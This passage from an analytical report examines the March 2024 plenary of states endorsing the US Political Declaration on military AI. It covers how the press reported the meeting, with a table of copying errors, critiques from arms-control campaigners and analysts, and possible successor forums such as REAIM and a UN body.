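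They also called the earlier American work largely nonpartisan. That claim has some support, since the Pentagon adopted the ethics principles behind the Declaration during Trump's first term. But their argument depends on whether the administration values being able to influence international norms, and the strategy it published two months later suggests that it doesn't.

Writing after A Coruña, Horowitz and Kahn no longer counted on the US government, and suggested that REAIM absorb some of the Declaration's capacity-building work under the leadership of middle powers such as the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain. They argued that these countries should keep inviting the United States and China without worrying much about how far either took part. They were concerned that armed forces were already adopting AI, with patchy policies and few chances to learn from one another, while diplomats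 concentrated on restrictions. They said it would be "a mistake" to wait for American policy to settle. The February article in Just Security likewise proposed that REAIM fill the gap on practical questions.

Some of the working groups' leaders could easily move to REAIM. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), a later list of the summit document's supporters, names 45 governments. They include Austria, Canada and Portugal, the leaders of the accountability and oversight groups, but not the United States or Bahrain, the leaders of the assurance group. REAIM would therefore be weakest on testing and safeguards, the subjects on which Mortelmans thought the Americans had most to offer.

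The other difficulty is REAIM's audience, because a defence ministry is less likely to describe a failed test in front of companies and campaigners. Stewart had valued the plenary because governments could discuss their problems privately with each other. REAIM could allow the same by holding closed sessions, which the organisers at A Coruña had already planned for part of the programme.

The third possibility is a new UN forum. Most states at the Geneva talks wanted one, according to Just Security, and some suggested it work on specific topics, such as how to design responsible systems. It would be open to every country, but the United States would almost certainly stay out under its current administration. Many governments also wanted to know what would happen to the separate talks on LAWS before committing. REAIM already has its fourth summit scheduled for April 2027 in Nairobi, hosted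 by Kenya.

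## How did outside commentators report and judge the meeting?

The plenary received little press coverage, and most of it goes back to Breaking Defense, an American defence news site. The site published a preview the week before, based on a background briefing by a single unnamed State Department official. Its second report, on 28 March, was based on interviews with Stewart and Mortelmans. No journalist appears to have sat in on the sessions. The only foreign delegate quoted in any account is Chernohorenko, whose remarks were released by her own ministry.

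### One preview and its copies

Before the meeting, Fox News ran an article that took its attendance forecast and the official's quotes from the preview and added a comment from an outside expert. TheBlaze's *U.S. to hold a meeting with dozens of allies* then reworked the Fox article, including the forecast. Military Africa's *Global Summit on responsible AI in Military Operations* (2024) was evidently also based on the preview, although it appeared ten days after the meeting ended. Two smaller outlets, GovConExec and Bawaba AI, summarised the second Breaking Defense report.

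The main exception is *Diplomatic Debate Over Autonomous Weapons Heats Up* (Klare, 2024), for which Klare obtained his own statement from Stewart. He wrote that the United States had convened the plenary "without much fanfare".

Small errors crept in as writers summarised one another or worked from early figures:

| Account | Statement | More reliable version |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News, TheBlaze | 53 countries signed in 2023 | 51 by 9 January 2024, 53 by mid-March |
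| Military Africa | 42 countries and over 100 delegates took part | 60 countries and 161 people |
| Klare | Nearly all of 52 signatories took part | 46 of 54 |
| GovConExec | 46 of 53 endorsing states took part | 46 of 54 (the 53 leaves out the United States) |
| Bawaba AI | Ukraine has expertise in AI for "conflict resolution" | Mortelmans spoke of AI "applied in conflict" |
| Palayer and Bruun | The meeting took place in Washington DC | College Park, Maryland |

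The preview, too, made an error, counting three African endorsing states and omitting Morocco, which was on the U.S. State Department's November 2023 list. Military Africa named the same three and presented the preview's examples of endorsing states as a list of participants.

None of these mistakes matters much individually. The greater danger is that repetition looks like confirmation. A reader who sees the figure of 42 countries in four outlets may not realize that all four are repeating one official's forecast. The public account is fairly reliable on the dates, the working groups and what American officials wanted people to know, but poor on anything those officials had no reason to mention, such as disagreements between delegations.

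### A mixed group without the main rivals

The Fox article quoted one outside expert, Mark Montgomery, who worked on cyber and technology policy at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. Speaking before the meeting, he called it "commendable" that the State Department was continuing the discussions, but he attached little importance to "a voluntary grouping of a hodgepodge of nations". He said the meeting was about "information sharing not policymaking" and that the countries whose military AI was most worrying would not be there.

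Breaking Defense named China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and India as absent from the Declaration, along with most Arab and Muslim-majority countries. Fox News added Saudi Arabia, Brazil and Israel. Depp also mentions Pakistan, the Philippines and, more surprisingly, Norway, a NATO member. None of these governments had endorsed the Declaration, but some may have been among the meeting's unnamed observers. Israel endorsed the Declaration later in the year.

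American officials defended the membership, though not in direct reply to Montgomery. The unnamed official said the list went well beyond the usual American allies and that the aim was practical capacity. At the State Department briefing that spring, Dean said the endorsing states came from every UN regional group and were at different stages in their use of military AI. He said this was "by design" because the United States wanted the measures to reflect "a genuine international consensus".

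Montgomery's "hodgepodge" and Dean's "diversity" describe the same mix of countries, and the value of that mix depends on the group's purpose. If the purpose is to stop armed forces from buying software they have not tested and do not understand, it makes sense to invite inexperienced governments. Portugal gains from testing its own systems whether or not China does the same. Montgomery fairly described this work as "information sharing", and the organisers might not have objected to the phrase.

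His point about the absentees is harder to answer. DefenseScoop quoted an official summary saying the Declaration also aimed to reduce the risk of "inadvertent conflict and escalation". That risk depends on how both sides in a confrontation behave, and several of America's most likely opponents had not endorsed the Declaration. A text without China, Russia and India also cannot express much of an international consensus. Depp supports the Declaration but concedes part of this, writing that talking only to those who already agree "is simply writing down an existing norm".

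It is unclear whether the United States could have done much to bring in China and Russia. Wang, reporting for the South China Morning Post in November 2023, cited analysts who thought China was more interested in multilateral discussions than in limiting its own military options. Project Ploughshares' *A first-ever resolution on autonomous weapons* described China and Russia as unlikely to join a "U.S.-dominated effort". But American authorship cannot fully explain China's absence. According to Palayer and Bruun, China also declined to join the outcome document of the second REAIM summit, which South Korea hosted. Dean said the United States remained open to constructive contributions from any country.

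### The UN talks and a binding ban

The charge that the Declaration was a way round the UN talks on LAWS came mainly from Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that Human Rights Watch (2025), one of its founders, puts at more than 270 organisations in 70 countries. In February 2023, the coalition's *USA announces feeble Political Declaration* (2023) set out its objections and compared the text with a proposal the United States had made at the UN with Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom. In that proposal, the six countries accepted that states must prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, but the Declaration did neither. For example, it did not rule out weapons that target people, or limit where and for how long a weapon may operate.

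Gizmodo collected blunter reactions from the day the first version of the Declaration was launched, thirteen months before the plenary. Ousman Noor of Stop Killer Robots called it "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years". Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch said it was not the time to "tinker with flawed political declarations" and urged the United States to help negotiate new law.

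Klare applied the argument to the meeting, describing the plenary and the conference that Austria was planning for April in Vienna as "dueling assemblies", one promoting voluntary constraints and the other a binding prohibition. The two meetings overlapped less than he suggests. He treats the Declaration as a set of constraints on autonomous weapons, but it covers all military AI.

Some governments endorsed the Declaration and also wanted a binding treaty. Austria agreed to lead the plenary's oversight group while Alexander Kmentt, its director of disarmament, was organising the Vienna conference. He later said the UN expert talks must move to negotiations on a binding instrument "as soon as possible", as quoted in Arms Control Today's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*. New Zealand and Spain had proposed talks on a binding ban, and both had endorsed the Declaration by the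 time of the plenary.

The officials answered that disagreement over LAWS should not prevent progress elsewhere. Stewart went further, telling Arms Control Today that she saw the various efforts "as consistent" and that the United States had supported Austria's resolution at the UN. She denied that the United States was resisting binding agreements as such, and said it wanted states to agree first on what they were prohibiting and how to check compliance.

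The Declaration does not appear to have drawn attention away from the UN. In December 2023, a month after the relaunch, 152 states voted for the resolution on autonomous weapons and four voted against. The expert group met in March and August 2024. Palayer and Bruun describe its discussions as constructive but note that it did not have to agree on a report that year. The General Assembly then adopted a second resolution and called for further consultations. The main obstacles to a treaty, the consensus rule and the opposition of leading military powers, existed before the Declaration.

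The campaigners' other complaint is still valid. The Declaration covers weapons, although officials spoke of LAWS as a separate dispute. It sets out how endorsing states should develop autonomous weapons responsibly but names none that they should not develop. Its defenders could reply that prohibitions belong in the UN talks, but the United States weakened that argument by opposing a binding instrument there.

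### Promises without penalties

Klare had also criticized the voluntary approach itself on 16 February 2023, the day the declaration was launched. In a press release from his employer, the Arms Control Association, titled *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023), he called the principles "comprehensive and commendable" but not readily enforceable. He said any state, including the United States, could endorse them, claim to follow them and then "violate them with impunity". The November revision added no means of enforcement, and Klare repeated the criticism in his article on the plenary.

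Stewart told him that sharing lessons would build states' capacity to carry out the measures. She argued to Arms Control Today that a treaty can also be unenforceable, citing the ban on weapons in space that Russia and China have long proposed without an accepted definition of such a weapon. Her point is a good argument against a hasty treaty, but it does not show that a voluntary text changes what armed forces do. Regular public reports on testing and legal reviews would have partly answered Klare's objection without a treaty, because outsiders could have compared the reports with a state's conduct.

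Dean overstated what the Declaration could do when he told journalists it would "ensure there is no accountability gap". At the UN, Austria, Costa Rica and others use that term for a legal problem. If an autonomous weapon kills civilians unlawfully, a court may be unable to convict an operator who could not have foreseen its behaviour, and Human Rights Watch sees significant obstacles to holding the weapon's programmers liable under civil law. Training and good records make such a case less likely and easier to investigate, but none of the Declaration's ten measures settles who would be responsible. Project Ploughshares pointed out that the United States and its allies had yet to discuss even what "appropriate care" meant.

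The Pentagon's AI memo of January 2026 apparently removed a requirement that operators of autonomous weapons be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). This would not clearly break the Declaration, because the drafters had cut the same words from it in November 2023. The voluntary Declaration is worded loosely enough that a government can lower its standards considerably and still say it complies.

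Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for a moratorium until states meet several conditions, among them meaningful human control over every system used in military operations. It also calls for all systems to be explainable and traceable. The campaign's demands now extend well beyond lethal autonomous weapons systems, into the wider field the Declaration was meant to cover.

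In a commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, Manoj Harjani warned on 10 January 2025 that the United States might abandon the voluntary Declaration, which had produced only one plenary. This was before Trump took office and the work stopped. Harjani thought states would struggle to impose enforceable limits without binding agreements, though he did not dismiss norms. He also found it "telling" that more countries had endorsed the second REAIM summit's document than the Declaration. The difference was small, 63 to 58 by Palayer and Bruun's figures, but the REAIM document had gained its endorsements in far less time.

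### Depp's advice

Lawfare, an online journal on law and national security, published Depp's article on 26 March 2024, six days after the plenary closed. He welcomed the Declaration as "a blueprint for a growing consensus" but did not mention the meeting. He may have finished writing before the meeting, and the fuller Breaking Defense report came out two days after his article.

His first recommendation was to recruit more states, especially undecided ones in Latin America, Africa and Southeast Asia. He singled out Norway and the Philippines because the United States hoped to base autonomous systems in countries such as the Philippines, and allied forces may refuse to operate alongside machines they consider unsafe. The Philippines had still not endorsed the Declaration by January 2025, when Harjani counted Singapore as the only Southeast Asian state supporting it. The Philippines had endorsed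 the REAIM document, so it did not oppose voluntary texts on military AI in general.

The drafters had removed the nuclear clause to win over reluctant states. Depp also proposed taking it up at the regular meetings of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, all of them nuclear powers, where China and Russia could join the American, British and French promise of human control. He expected resistance, especially from Russia. If the two refused, the other three could seek support among the wider membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and put pressure on them. India, Pakistan and Israel could sign the joint statement or adopt their own national policies.

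This advice was close to official thinking. Dean said that spring that the United States would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia among the five powers. In November 2024, Biden and Xi separately agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, should make decisions about using nuclear weapons. This partly met the American aim, but Russia was not a party to the agreement.

Depp wanted more governments to sign the declaration, while the organisers focused the plenary on helping existing signatories keep their promises. These aims compete to some extent, because every government that joins without much expertise needs help from the few that have it.

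### The record in the SIPRI yearbook

Palayer and Bruun give the plenary one paragraph in their chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's 2025 yearbook, a standard reference work on arms and disarmament. They report that the endorsing states met in March 2024 and formed three working groups, and they describe each group's subject. They don't mention the attendance or which countries led the groups.

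For the meeting and its groups, they cite a State Department announcement, the second Breaking Defense report and the recording of the October 2024 side event, all of which relay what the organisers or participants chose to make public. They do not cite CISSM's article, which gives the correct location. They write that the United States presented the Declaration as a complement to other forums, including those on autonomous weapons, but do not mention the campaigners' charge that it undermined those forums.
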